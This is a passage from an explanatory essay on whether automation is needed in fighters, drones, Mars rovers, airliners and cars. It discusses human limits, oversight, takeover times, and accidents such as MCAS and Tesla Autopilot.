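In the latest count, AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. One of the pilots passed out in an F-16 during a training manoeuvre. The system rolled the aircraft upright, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

A save is easier to verify here than with automatic braking in cars, because the onboard data record that the aircraft was heading for the ground and that the pilot wasn't responding. But AFRL counts only successes, and nobody can calculate the system's success rate without knowing how many crashes it failed to prevent. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes into terrain, but AFRL also helped develop it. After the first aircraft had received the system, the test squadron was still fixing problems found in service. A stored map can also leave out a new radio mast,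 and it never includes other aircraft.

Auto GCAS is the best evidence that a pilot's physical limits can make automation necessary, because a lone pilot who has passed out can't fly the aircraft or respond to a warning. Yet the system has very little autonomy. Engineers chose its one manoeuvre in advance, and it doesn't have to recognise objects, unlike a car that must tell a pedestrian from a shadow. It is an early case of runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor overrides the normal controller only at a specified limit.

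### Flying from the ground

Taking the pilot out of the aircraft removes the problem of acceleration, but someone on the ground can still fly the aircraft. Remote pilots sit at 1 G and are not killed if it crashes. They can also work in shifts, which matters for a drone such as the Global Hawk that can stay up for more than 30 hours. Acceleration, danger and fatigue are therefore reasons to have no pilot on board, but they are reasons for autonomy only if the link to the ground is too slow, is too easy to jam or carries too little data for the job.

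Many long-range drones use satellites in geostationary orbit, about 35,800 km above the equator. A picture has to go up to the satellite and down to the pilot, and the command has to make the same trip back. The delay is at least

4 × 35,800 km ÷ 300,000 km/s = 0.48 s.

Video compression, encryption and ground networks typically bring the total delay to between one and two seconds. An opponent turning at 20 degrees a second changes direction by 20 to 40 degrees in that time, and the remote pilot's reaction time adds to the delay. A remote pilot therefore can't fly a close dogfight by hand, although the delay hardly matters on a patrol.

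Other links are much faster. Through a satellite 550 km up, the same four trips take about 7 milliseconds, though delays in practice are usually a few hundredths of a second. A direct radio signal travels 200 km and back in about a millisecond, but the curve of the Earth limits direct radio to roughly 400 km between a ground station and an aircraft at 10,000 m. The argument from delay is strongest for geostationary links and may weaken as air forces move to lower satellites.

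Jamming is harder to overcome, because a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If a drone is 100 km from its controller and 20 km from an equally powerful jammer, the jamming signal arrives 25 times as strong as the controller's. Directional aerials and rapid changes of frequency help, but the enemy can bring more jammers. The radio link also has limited capacity. If each drone sends 5 megabits of video a second, a hundred drones need 500 megabits a second, and they may have to share the link with everyone else in the area.

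A drone that loses its link on patrol can fly home. But in a dogfight that predictable path would make it an easy target, and it can't stop and wait like a rover. If commanders want drones to fight at close range where the enemy can jam them, the drones have to choose their own manoeuvres.

### The X-62A

Software first attracted wide attention for dogfighting in August 2020, when a program from a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil in a simulated contest run by DARPA. The program received the opponent's exact position, which no real sensor provides, and it favoured head-on gun attacks that training rules forbid.

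The US Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that researchers can reprogram between flights. AI programs flew it 12 times in December 2022, according to *X-62 VISTA điều khiển bằng AI thực hiện thành công 27 vụ*, an article in the Vietnamese outlet Soha. In 2023, during a series of 21 test flights, the X-62A fought a crewed F-16 within visual range. The two aircraft came within about 600 m of each other at a combined speed of 1,900 km/h. If they were flying head-on, they would close that gap in just over a second. Test pilots stayed on board and could switch the AI off at any time.

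In May 2024 the AI flew Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 mph in pursuit of another jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). In a later test, the aircraft evaded a simulated missile (AIAA, 2026, *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI*).

In April 2026 the software worked from a real sensor instead of simulated target data. An infrared pod tracked a crewed T-38 jet and sent the data to an AI agent, which steered the X-62A into position behind or near the T-38. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. The company made both the pod and the software, and it doesn't say how many intercepts were attempted or how hard the T-38 tried to get away.

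The aircraft is due to get a new radar, more sensors and computing power, and modern data links. In EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the Air Force Test Pilot School describes the April flights as a step towards AI control of "multiple sensors and air vehicles". An agent that controls its sensors can choose where to point them as well as where to fly. In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, the machine would then also take over part of information acquisition.

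DARPA has begun similar work with other F-16s. Military Embedded Systems' *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA* reports that an AI agent has flown one of them, fitted with an autonomy kit, from a base in Florida.

These flights are good evidence that software can manoeuvre a fighter close to another aircraft. They provide much less evidence about the body's limits, because every X-62A flight with a pilot on board has to stay within what that pilot can bear.

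### Collaborative combat aircraft

The US Air Force is already buying uncrewed jets, which it calls collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), to fly alongside its fighters. In June 2026 it ordered the first production models, the FQ-42A from General Atomics and the FQ-44A from Anduril. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) reports a target of more than 150 by the end of the decade and roughly 1,000 eventually. In September the Air Force Secretary, Troy Meink, set a further target of at least 500 by 2032.

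The programme is still at an early stage. 45eNord.ca's *L'USAF commande la production du FQ-42 de General Atomics et du FQ-44* (2026) reports that one of General Atomics' prototypes crashed earlier in 2026, which interrupted its tests. Three companies are competing to supply the software that will fly the aircraft. At the end of September, the Air Force had not yet chosen between them and the FQ-42A had not fired a live missile, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*.

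Anduril's prototype fired one at a digital target over the Mojave Desert on 15 July. According to Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), the prototype's software received the target data and a human operator then authorised the shot. The Air Force says only a human may authorise the release of a weapon.

The Air Force's stated reasons for these aircraft are not about the limits of the pilot's body. If those limits were the main reason, it would presumably advertise turns that no pilot could withstand. General Ken Wilsbach, its chief of staff, said the aircraft would "generate mass", meaning numbers, and Military Times adds that they take on risks that would otherwise fall to pilots. General Atomics promotes its design as modular and low-cost, according to Evertiq's *US Air Force awards GA-ASI production contract for FQ-42A CCA* (2026).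 An unofficial estimate quoted by Primary Ignition puts the first 150 at about $4.5 billion, or $30 million each, well under half the price of an F-35.

Designing an aircraft for extreme manoeuvres makes it harder to keep the price low. The wings have to carry nine times the aircraft's weight at 9 G and twelve times at 12 G, so the structure must be stronger and usually heavier. The drag from producing that lift grows with the square of the acceleration, so it is 78% higher at 12 G than at 9 G, and the aircraft needs a more powerful engine or loses speed. In return, the turn radius at 250 m/s falls from about 710 m to about 530 m. Air-to-air missiles already turn much harder than any fighter, so a designer with money to spare may do better to buy more missiles or more aircraft.

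## The opposing view: autonomy is a choice, and people should keep control

In nearly every case described so far, a machine was needed because of a decision people had made. Engineers made the F-16 unstable, air forces sent fighters out with one pilot, and NASA wanted Perseverance to drive 12 km in 85 sols. Sceptics of autonomy think its advocates often forget these decisions and present a preference as a necessity. They object to the idea that engineering naturally progresses towards removing people, though few object to clever machines themselves.

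### Mindell's history

David Mindell, a historian of engineering at MIT, has built navigation systems for deep-sea robots and flies aircraft. Mindell (2015), in *Our Robots, Ourselves*, rejects three "myths": that technology progresses from crewed vehicles through remote control to full autonomy, that machines take over human jobs one for one, and that a machine can operate entirely on its own. He rejects the third because a machine independent of all human direction would be useless.

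His central claim is that, historically, whatever robots do in the laboratory, people tend to add approvals and interventions as the machines get closer to places where lives and valuable resources are at stake. An early example in the book is the search for Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Three robotic submarines took turns scanning the seabed about 3 km down. They had no cable to the ship, but they worked alone only between visits to it. Whenever one surfaced, engineers spent about 45 minutes downloading its sonar data and another half hour processing them. After five days people spotted a debris field on their screens and sent the robots back to photograph it from about 9 m above.

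Mindell also describes cases in which better technology led to less autonomy. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why fully autonomous robot cars hail from the 20th century*, he says that Soviet spacecraft were more automated than NASA's in the 1960s and 1970s mainly because Soviet technology was less advanced. Apollo's digital computer let astronauts control the Moon landings. *Should cars be fully driverless?* (Dizikes, 2015) reports that better communications made fully automated submersibles less useful, because even a little contact with people made the vehicles more effective. Mindell would aim for the "perfect five", the middle of Sheridan's ten-level scale, with a person who can turn the autonomy on when it helps.

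Mindell's view of cars has held up less well. In 2015 he expected driverless cars only in niches such as campuses and military bases, and asked who had shown that they were safer. Waymo has since carried paying passengers in several American cities without a driver. In the company's own studies, covering tens of millions of miles, its cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo staff still advise cars that get stuck, which Mindell could call part of the "wrapper of human control" he finds around every autonomous system. But if remote advisers and programmers who left long ago both count as human control, no machine could be evidence against his claim.

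The claim that people intervene more as the stakes rise is easier to test, and NASA's Perseverance rover is evidence against it. It is irreplaceable, yet it chose its own path for most of its driving, unlike NASA's earlier rovers.

### Ability and permission

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, argue that the word "autonomy" mixes up two properties: self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. Over-trust means giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify, and under-reliance means giving it less. The paper's example of under-reliance is the early Mars rovers, which could do more than NASA allowed. A large team of engineers directed them in detail because the consequences of a failure would have been so serious.

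The example shows that people can also keep too much control, so this paper isn't simply a case for more of it. Bradshaw and colleagues want machines whose ability and freedom grow together, and which people can understand and redirect. They also accept that minimising human involvement makes sense in some factory jobs. NASA's Remote Agent, an early program for directing distant spacecraft, was meant for situations where signal delay would prevent a timely response from Earth.

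They object to replacing people because, as Parasuraman and colleagues pointed out, automation changes people's work instead of just removing it. Organisations also tend to use any improvement to demand more or faster work, which the paper calls the law of stretched systems. In the workload example, the overloaded pilot's tasks needed 1.1 times the attention available. If automation cuts the share for holding formation from 0.6 to 0.2, the total falls to 0.7. If a commander then adds two drones that each need 0.2, the total returns to 1.1, and the pilot again seems to need more automation.

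Military buyers often expect automation to bring smaller crews, shorter training and fewer errors. In *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018) say automation rarely delivers what is promised.

### Shneiderman's two dimensions

On Sheridan's scale, more automation always means less human control. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, replaces the scale with a graph that has automation on one axis and human control on the other, so both can be high. A phone camera, for example, focuses and sets the exposure automatically, while the photographer chooses the picture and can override the settings. He thinks other combinations suit some devices, such as a piano, which has high human control and little automation, or an airbag, which has the reverse.

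High automation and human control are easiest to combine when the person and the machine decide different things, or decide at different times. Planners choose Perseverance's waypoints and AutoNav chooses the path between them. Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in charge until about the last second and a half. But when a car has half a second to start braking, the driver can't also make that decision, so high automation leaves the driver little control at that moment. The driver still controls earlier choices, such as how fast to go.

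### What a claim of need must rule out

By the test of need set out earlier, an advocate has to show that no simpler machine, slower mission or available person would be enough. The main alternatives look like this in the three cases:

| Alternative | Car facing a sudden obstacle | Fighter | Mars rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the mission | Works, but journeys take longer | Gentler turns spare the pilot but may lose the fight | Works for driving, not for landing |
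| Warn earlier | Helps if there is still time to brake | No use to an unconscious pilot | Better maps allow longer planned drives |
| Add crew | A passenger can warn but not brake | A second pilot can take over, but adds weight and risks another life | More planners can cover late shifts but can't shorten the signal delay |
| Use fixed automation | Can brake, but must still recognise the obstacle | Enough for stability and Auto GCAS | Can stop at an obstacle but not find a way round it |
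| Move the person closer | Already in the car | Already on board; a drone's controller could fly nearby | Astronauts in Mars orbit could steer with little delay |

Alternatives can also be combined. In the earlier braking example, a driver with a 1.5-second delay could stop within 80 m from 88 km/h. If an alarm cut the delay to 1.25 seconds, the driver could stop within the same distance from 93 km/h. At the original 108 km/h, even an alert driver would crash, so driving at that speed does require automatic braking.

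### Steering robots from orbit

Moving the person closer may be possible even for Mars. Astronauts on the International Space Station have rehearsed it by operating robots on Earth, as a crew orbiting Mars or the Moon might operate robots on the surface.

In 2013 three astronauts took turns commanding a NASA rover in California as it surveyed a site and unrolled plastic film that stood in for a radio antenna on the Moon. In 2015 the Danish astronaut Andreas Mogensen drove a European Space Agency rover in the Netherlands to a test board and used its arm to push a metal pin into a hole. The clearance was about a sixth of a millimetre, so he relied on a joystick that let him feel the forces on the arm. His first attempt took 45 minutes and his second took less than 10. In 2019 Luca Parmitano used a similar control to collect rocks with a rover in a Dutch hangar, while geologists advised him.

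In the two European experiments, a signal took about 0.8 seconds to go down and back because it travelled through relay satellites in geostationary orbit. A rover at Perseverance's top speed would move about 3.4 cm in that time, compared with 63 m during an exchange between Mars and Earth. For a crew in a stationary orbit 17,000 km above Mars, the signal's round trip would take about 0.11 seconds.

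These experiments show that people can do delicate work through a delay of just under a second. They involved only a few astronauts at prepared sites and included no comparison with an autonomous robot or a team on Earth, so they can't show how much more science a crew in orbit would do.

Mindell doubts that Mars science needs such a crew. The Space Review's article on *Our Robots, Ourselves* describes his disagreement with Steve Squyres, the lead scientist for Spirit and Opportunity, who said a geologist on the spot could do in days what took the rovers years. Mindell replied that few people give speed as the reason for going to Mars. Nothing in geology requires quick control, and he asked whether doing it faster was a "$100 billion problem". His reasoning also weakens the case for AutoNav, because if the geology isn't urgent, the rover can wait for planners in California to choose its route.

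### Needs that competition creates

In a dogfight, the opponent largely determines how much time a pilot has. If both pilots take two seconds to respond to each other's moves, neither is too slow. If one side then installs software that responds in half a second, the other side's pilot becomes too slow, even though that pilot's response time hasn't changed. Rivalry has then given the second air force a real need for a machine.

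The US Air Force has used this kind of reasoning. The abstract of a report in Zacharias's *Autonomous Horizons* series notes that potential adversaries are investing in autonomy and concludes that "the time is right that we do as well". The two sides could agree to keep people in control, but such an agreement would be hard to check because an aircraft looks the same from outside whichever software is flying it. Each side would also gain by cheating if the other kept its word.

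A wish to save on staff can also look like a need for autonomy. At the conference that C4ISRNET covered, Charles Shoemaker of a US Army research centre said common motives for making ground vehicles autonomous included reducing operators' work and letting one person or crew control several vehicles. An army willing to train and pay more operators could get much of the same benefit without autonomy.

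### Flying airliners with fewer pilots

Airliners are the clearest example of how cutting staff can create work for machines. According to *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years* (Boy, 2020), transoceanic flights had a technical crew of five until the 1950s. The radio operator was the first to be removed. Inertial navigation replaced the navigator in the 1970s, and new equipment for monitoring the engines and other systems replaced the flight engineer in the 1980s. Not everyone accepted the last change, and researchers had to develop ways of measuring workload and performance to show that a crew of two was as safe as a crew of three.

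According to Travel Tomorrow, the aircraft makers Airbus and Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) between 2019 and 2022 for permission to have one pilot fly during the cruise while the other rests outside the cockpit. Both would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing. The industry calls this extended minimum-crew operations. One aim is to reduce the number of pilots on long-haul flights, which often carry extra pilots so that they can take turns resting.

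EASA commissioned a study, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, that drew on published research, interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concludes that nobody can currently show that the arrangement would be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit.

One reason is that the lone pilot might fall ill. In a simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. Cameras and heart or brain sensors are not yet as good as a fellow pilot at detecting this, especially when the pilot is only partly impaired. Medical screening cannot predict more than half of such events.

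The resting pilot might also be slow to take over. People can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, so an aircraft might have to fly itself safely for more than half an hour. The simulator experiment found no effect of grogginess on performance, but few pilots took part. Most participants in the other experiment struggled to follow the rule that kept a newly woken pilot out of decisions for 15 minutes, and several considered it unrealistic in an emergency.

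A lone pilot also has nobody to catch mistakes. In one simulated flight, the pilot chose to divert to an unsuitable airport, and the crew corrected the choice only after the second pilot returned. Software could check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found no substitute for the other things a colleague notices. The second pilot is therefore harder to replace than the navigator, whose main task engineers could describe in advance.

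Even going to the toilet is a problem. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between visits on average, but the lone pilot would have to stay strapped in throughout each rest period, and those in the study lasted up to two and a half hours.

The researchers couldn't judge how well the planned systems would work, because the manufacturers had not given them details, so the finding does not prove danger. They also expected no economic benefit if the present limits on pilots' working hours remain. Airlines would have to pay for new equipment, procedures and training, and would save on pilots only if regulators let a crew of two work longer flights.

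Pilots' representatives welcomed the result and, in a statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, warned against compromising safety for "commercial convenience". Pilots have an interest in protecting their jobs, as manufacturers do in selling aircraft, but the study supports the pilots' point that the second pilot still does useful work.

EASA accepts the finding and first wants proof that new cockpit technology makes normal two-pilot flights safer. It has postponed its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). Work on AI in the cockpit continues, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards specific requirements for different uses of AI in aviation.

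In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration also became stricter about some business jets, saying it would stop exempting certain Cessna Citations from the requirement for two pilots. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that, when flown by one pilot, these jets had accidents at about twice the rate of Citations certified under the rules for smaller aircraft. The agency had to make assumptions about how many pilots were on board, and it also cited poor training and falsified records, so the lack of a second pilot may not explain the whole difference.

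### The advocates' replies

Advocates of autonomy answer that the alternatives have drawbacks too. At Curiosity's best monthly pace, Perseverance's planned 12 km would have taken about 240 sols instead of 85. The extra five months would have used up part of the life of a rover that nobody can repair. Leaving emergency braking to drivers also leads to more deaths.

They can also point out that many aircraft already have only one pilot. The National Research Council notes that accidents in American general aviation, which includes most private flying, killed 432 people in 2012, whereas the country's commercial airlines had no deaths from 2010 to 2012. Hiring a second pilot for every private flight is unrealistic, but software could do part of the job, such as monitoring the aircraft's systems. The same software may make a small private aircraft safer by assisting its only pilot, but make an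 airliner less safe if it replaces a pilot.

The advocates' other reply is that someone who cannot act in time is not in control. If a machine allows half a second to veto its decision and the operator needs a second and a half, the operator cannot use the veto. The veto may even do harm, because the operator can take the blame for an outcome they had no chance to change.

Sceptics can accept this and look for control at an earlier stage. Mindell asks where the people are, who they are, what they are doing and when they are doing it. An airbag fires without anyone pressing a button, but engineers decided years earlier how violent a crash must be to set it off. This works well when engineers can anticipate the situations that matter. When a car encounters a situation they never imagined, their rules are less useful, and neither they nor the driver may have much control.

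### Facts and values

Some of these disagreements are about facts, and better evidence should bring the two sides closer. Researchers can measure whether a sensor notices a pilot's stroke as quickly as a colleague would, or whether driverless cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

Experiments won't settle how long a rover's scientists should be willing to wait, or whether a person must authorise every use of a weapon. Mindell would rather technology engaged people with the world than insulated them from it, but other people would be glad to sleep while their car drives them to work. An experiment couldn't show that either preference is wrong.

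Questions about safety often mix the two. Suppose removing a pilot saved an airline $2,000 a flight, the aircraft carried 300 people, and a regulator valued each life at $13 million, close to the figure American transport officials use. The saving would balance an added risk of one fatal crash in

300 × $13,000,000 ÷ $2,000 = 1.95 million flights,

if everyone on board died. Airliners worldwide now have roughly one fatal accident in several million flights, so this calculation could justify more than doubling the danger. EASA requires a smaller crew to be at least as safe as the present one, so it would reject the change even if everyone agreed on the numbers.

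## Does automation relieve the operator or leave a harder job?

Advocates of autonomy expect a person's job to become easier when a machine takes over part of it. Many sceptics expect it to become harder, because somebody still has to watch the machine and step in when it fails. Drivers generally rate automated driving as less demanding than driving by hand, which supports the advocates, but ratings of ordinary drives don't measure how well people cope when the automation fails.

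### Bainbridge's ironies

The sceptics' argument owes most to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about people who run industrial plants. She argued that when designers try to automate the job of an operator they consider unreliable, they can automate only the parts they know how to specify. The operator keeps "an arbitrary collection of tasks", usually watching the automatic system and taking over when something goes wrong.

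Monitoring an automated system is hard because almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that an alarm has to do the monitoring, but then somebody must notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators also can't check a computer's decisions in real time if it works faster and processes more factors than they can. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, even though engineers may have installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough.

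Operators also lose their manual skills when automation takes over control. An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few small adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. After years of only monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner again. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never learn those skills.

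Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to an alarm has no such time. The automatic system may also have hidden the fault by compensating for it. For example, an autopilot can hold the wings level against a growing fuel imbalance until it reaches its limit and disconnects, and the aircraft suddenly starts to roll. Taking over therefore requires more skill than usual from an operator who has had little practice. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene.

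Bainbridge suggested regular hands-on practice or simulator training, but engineers can't simulate faults they haven't thought of. Where stopping is simple and cheap, she wanted the machine to shut itself down. Where a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

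Bainbridge thought automation sometimes helps the operator. She cited simulator research in which people did better by hand when they had one thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit. She took this to mean that help is most useful when workload is high, which fits the argument for giving fighter pilots more automation. However, she mostly reasons from small studies, so each step of her argument needs its own evidence.

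### Watching for rare failures

Bainbridge relied on the work of the British psychologist Norman Mackworth for the limits of attention. Mackworth had studied why wartime radar operators missed targets. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second, for two hours. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps, which happened 12 times in each half hour. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

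Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Mackworth's volunteers declined less than that suggests, and still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps at the end. But they had a jump to find every few minutes, whereas a driver may go months without seeing a serious failure.

People also have less reason to watch a machine that is reliable. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues asked volunteers to steer a simulated aircraft, manage its fuel and monitor an automatic system that dealt with engine faults. The volunteers noticed about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when the system alternated between more and less reliable periods. Volunteers who only had to monitor the system noticed nearly all of its failures in both cases.

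The last result suggests that people can monitor well for a while but stop when other work competes for their attention. Researchers call this complacency, though it may be a sensible way to divide limited time. The system in the experiment failed far more often than the automation in a production car would, so drivers on the road have even more reason to stop checking it.

### Taking back control of a car

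In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 experiments on how quickly drivers resume control, with 4,556 participants in total. They defined take-over time as the time from a request to take over, or a visible hazard, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. It usually includes looking up, deciding what to do and moving the hands and feet back to the controls.

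The average was 2.72 seconds, but the mean for different groups ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Comparisons within experiments show some of the reasons:

| Change in conditions | Average effect on take-over time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the deadline | 1.35 s longer |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s longer |
| Doing a visual task with the hands free | 0.29 s longer |
| Receiving a request to take over, compared with none | 0.58 s shorter |
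| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 s shorter |

Drivers take longer to respond when they have more time, so the overall average overstates how long they need. In highly urgent situations, they took an average of 2.25 seconds. At 30 m/s, a car travels about 68 m before the driver responds.

Average take-over times also don't show how slow some drivers are, as Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving*. If take-over times averaged 2.72 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.36 seconds, and followed a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, one driver in 20 would take more than 5.3 seconds and one in 100 more than 7.3 seconds. A car at 30 m/s travels 219 m in 7.3 seconds.

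Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car, and the participants generally knew they were in a study. Since people are a second faster on their next attempt, a driver who has never experienced a failure may be slower than these averages suggest.

### Touching the controls before understanding the scene

A driver can take the wheel quickly without knowing what to do next. Martens and Zhang stress that the 2019 analysis measured how soon drivers acted, not how well. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite considered that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds to take over successfully. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) reviews timing and performance together, and cites evidence that drivers with more time respond later but take over better.

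In 2017 Zhenji Lu and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tried to measure directly how long people take to understand a traffic scene. They showed 34 people clips of motorway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan. Participants' accuracy in placing the cars stopped improving after about 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgments of the cars' relative speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. They were watching a screen with full attention and had no car to control, but the result suggests that a driver may take the wheel several seconds before understanding the traffic well.

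Even drivers who are looking at a hazard may fail to avoid it. In a study published in 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo had drivers supervise very reliable automation on a test track. Near the end of a drive, the automation failed to respond to a stationary car or a large bag in the car's path. Of the 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it. Many seem to have expected the car to deal with it and not to have realised that they had to act.

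### MCAS

Boeing relied on pilots to take over within seconds when it designed the 737 MAX. The aircraft's large engines sit further forward than those of earlier 737s and tend to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilts the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. The original version used a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a false reading could make MCAS push the nose down in normal flight.

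Boeing's analysts assumed that a crew would recognise this problem and respond to correct it within about three seconds. MCAS moved the tail at about 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time, so a pilot who responded after three seconds would have to undo about 0.8 degrees, and one who took ten seconds would have to undo the full 2.5. MCAS could also start again five seconds after the pilot's correction. Congressional investigators later reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic.

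False sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The false readings also set off a stall warning and made the speed and altitude displays disagree. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had left out these alarms when it tested how pilots would respond. The Lion Air pilots had never been told that MCAS existed, and the captain countered it more than 20 times without finding the cause.

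The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew recovered from the same fault on the same aircraft by cutting the power to the tail's motor, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand.

The accidents fit only part of Bainbridge's argument. The pilots were flying by hand soon after take-off, so they weren't bored monitors. They struggled to diagnose a rare failure amid several alarms, with little time and, in one case, no knowledge of the system. Boeing's redesign relies less on a quick diagnosis because MCAS now compares two sensors and acts only once each time they show a high angle.

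### Crash rates with partial automation

Experiments can show that takeovers are difficult without showing whether automation makes driving more dangerous overall. A system might cause some crashes by making drivers less attentive, but prevent more by keeping a steady distance and staying in lane. Researchers have looked for the net effect in cars with partial automation (SAE level 2), which still need a supervising driver.

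In 2021 the Highway Loss Data Institute, which studies insurance claims for American insurers, found that claims for damage to other people's property were 8% lower for Nissans with automatic emergency braking (AEB) than for those without it, and 13% lower for BMWs. Adding partial automation brought no further reduction. But the analysts had to include claims from every kind of road, while drivers use partial automation mainly on motorways.

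In *Convenience or safety system?* (2024), Cicchino, a researcher at its sister organisation IIHS, looked at motorways separately. She used police reports from 17 states and mileage estimates based on odometer readings. The cars with partial automation were compared with similar cars that had only emergency braking or lane-departure prevention:

| Type of crash | Motorways and similar roads | Other roads with limits up to 35 mph |
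|---|---|---|
| Nissan hits the vehicle in front | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Nissan leaves its lane | 25% lower | 31% lower |
| BMW leaves its lane | 11% lower, not significant | No significant difference |

Nissans with the system crashed less on motorways, but they also crashed less on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the system and it often can't operate. Something else, such as who bought the cars, probably explains at least part of the difference. Lane-departure crashes also fell more at night, so better headlights may have helped. IIHS (2024) called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

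This is weak evidence of a benefit rather than evidence of harm. Cicchino didn't know how often drivers used the systems or whether the systems were on during a crash, and the designs are now old. Even an excellent system could prevent only a small share of crashes. In 2021, the relevant crashes on interstate highways made up 6% of all crashes that American police recorded. If drivers used partial automation for half their distance on those roads, it could prevent at most 3% of recorded crashes.

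Tesla publishes much more favourable figures. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) reports them as about 5.1 million miles per major collision with the company's supervised self-driving system, compared with 0.7 million for American driving in general. The comparison doesn't account for differences in cars, drivers or trips, and drivers can switch the system off when the road looks difficult. Attentive drivers also prevent crashes while supervising the system, so the figure can't show how the software would perform alone.

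### Tesla Autopilot

American regulators studied what drivers were doing before crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Those crashes killed 14 people.

Investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for more than ten seconds in 19 of those 59. A car at 30 m/s travels 150 m in five seconds, which is further than the surprised driver in the earlier braking example needed to stop. Yet in 82% of the 135 cases where investigators could identify the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

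In another 55 crashes, the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while the car continued to control its speed. A firm movement of the wheel was enough to switch it off. In 43 of these cases, the crash came less than five seconds later, so the driver had little time to realise which part of the system was still working.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how much it could do. The system resisted when drivers tried to steer and switched off its steering if they persisted, while competitors' systems let drivers adjust the steering and then resumed steering. Autopilot's name also suggested that the car needed no supervision. Tesla recalled all its American cars with Autopilot in December 2023 to add stronger controls for keeping drivers attentive.

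These findings fit the complacency experiments, but they come only from crashes. The agency couldn't count how often drivers took over in time or Autopilot prevented a crash, and gaps in Tesla's data left the overall crash rate uncertain. The findings show that many drivers failed to supervise Autopilot adequately, but they don't show that people using it crash more often than people driving by hand.

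The Washington Times (2024) reported that when NHTSA closed this investigation in April 2024, it opened another into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA also closed a separate inquiry into Teslas that braked suddenly with nothing ahead. It said the demonstrated hazard was low, but that closing the inquiry did not mean there was no defect.

### Keeping the driver engaged

One response to these problems is to keep the driver involved. Driver monitoring uses cameras to check where the driver is looking, or sensors to check for hands on the wheel, and warns the driver when attention lapses. Shared control lets the driver steer while the system is on, so the driver still makes small corrections. This practice addresses some of Bainbridge's concern about fading skills.

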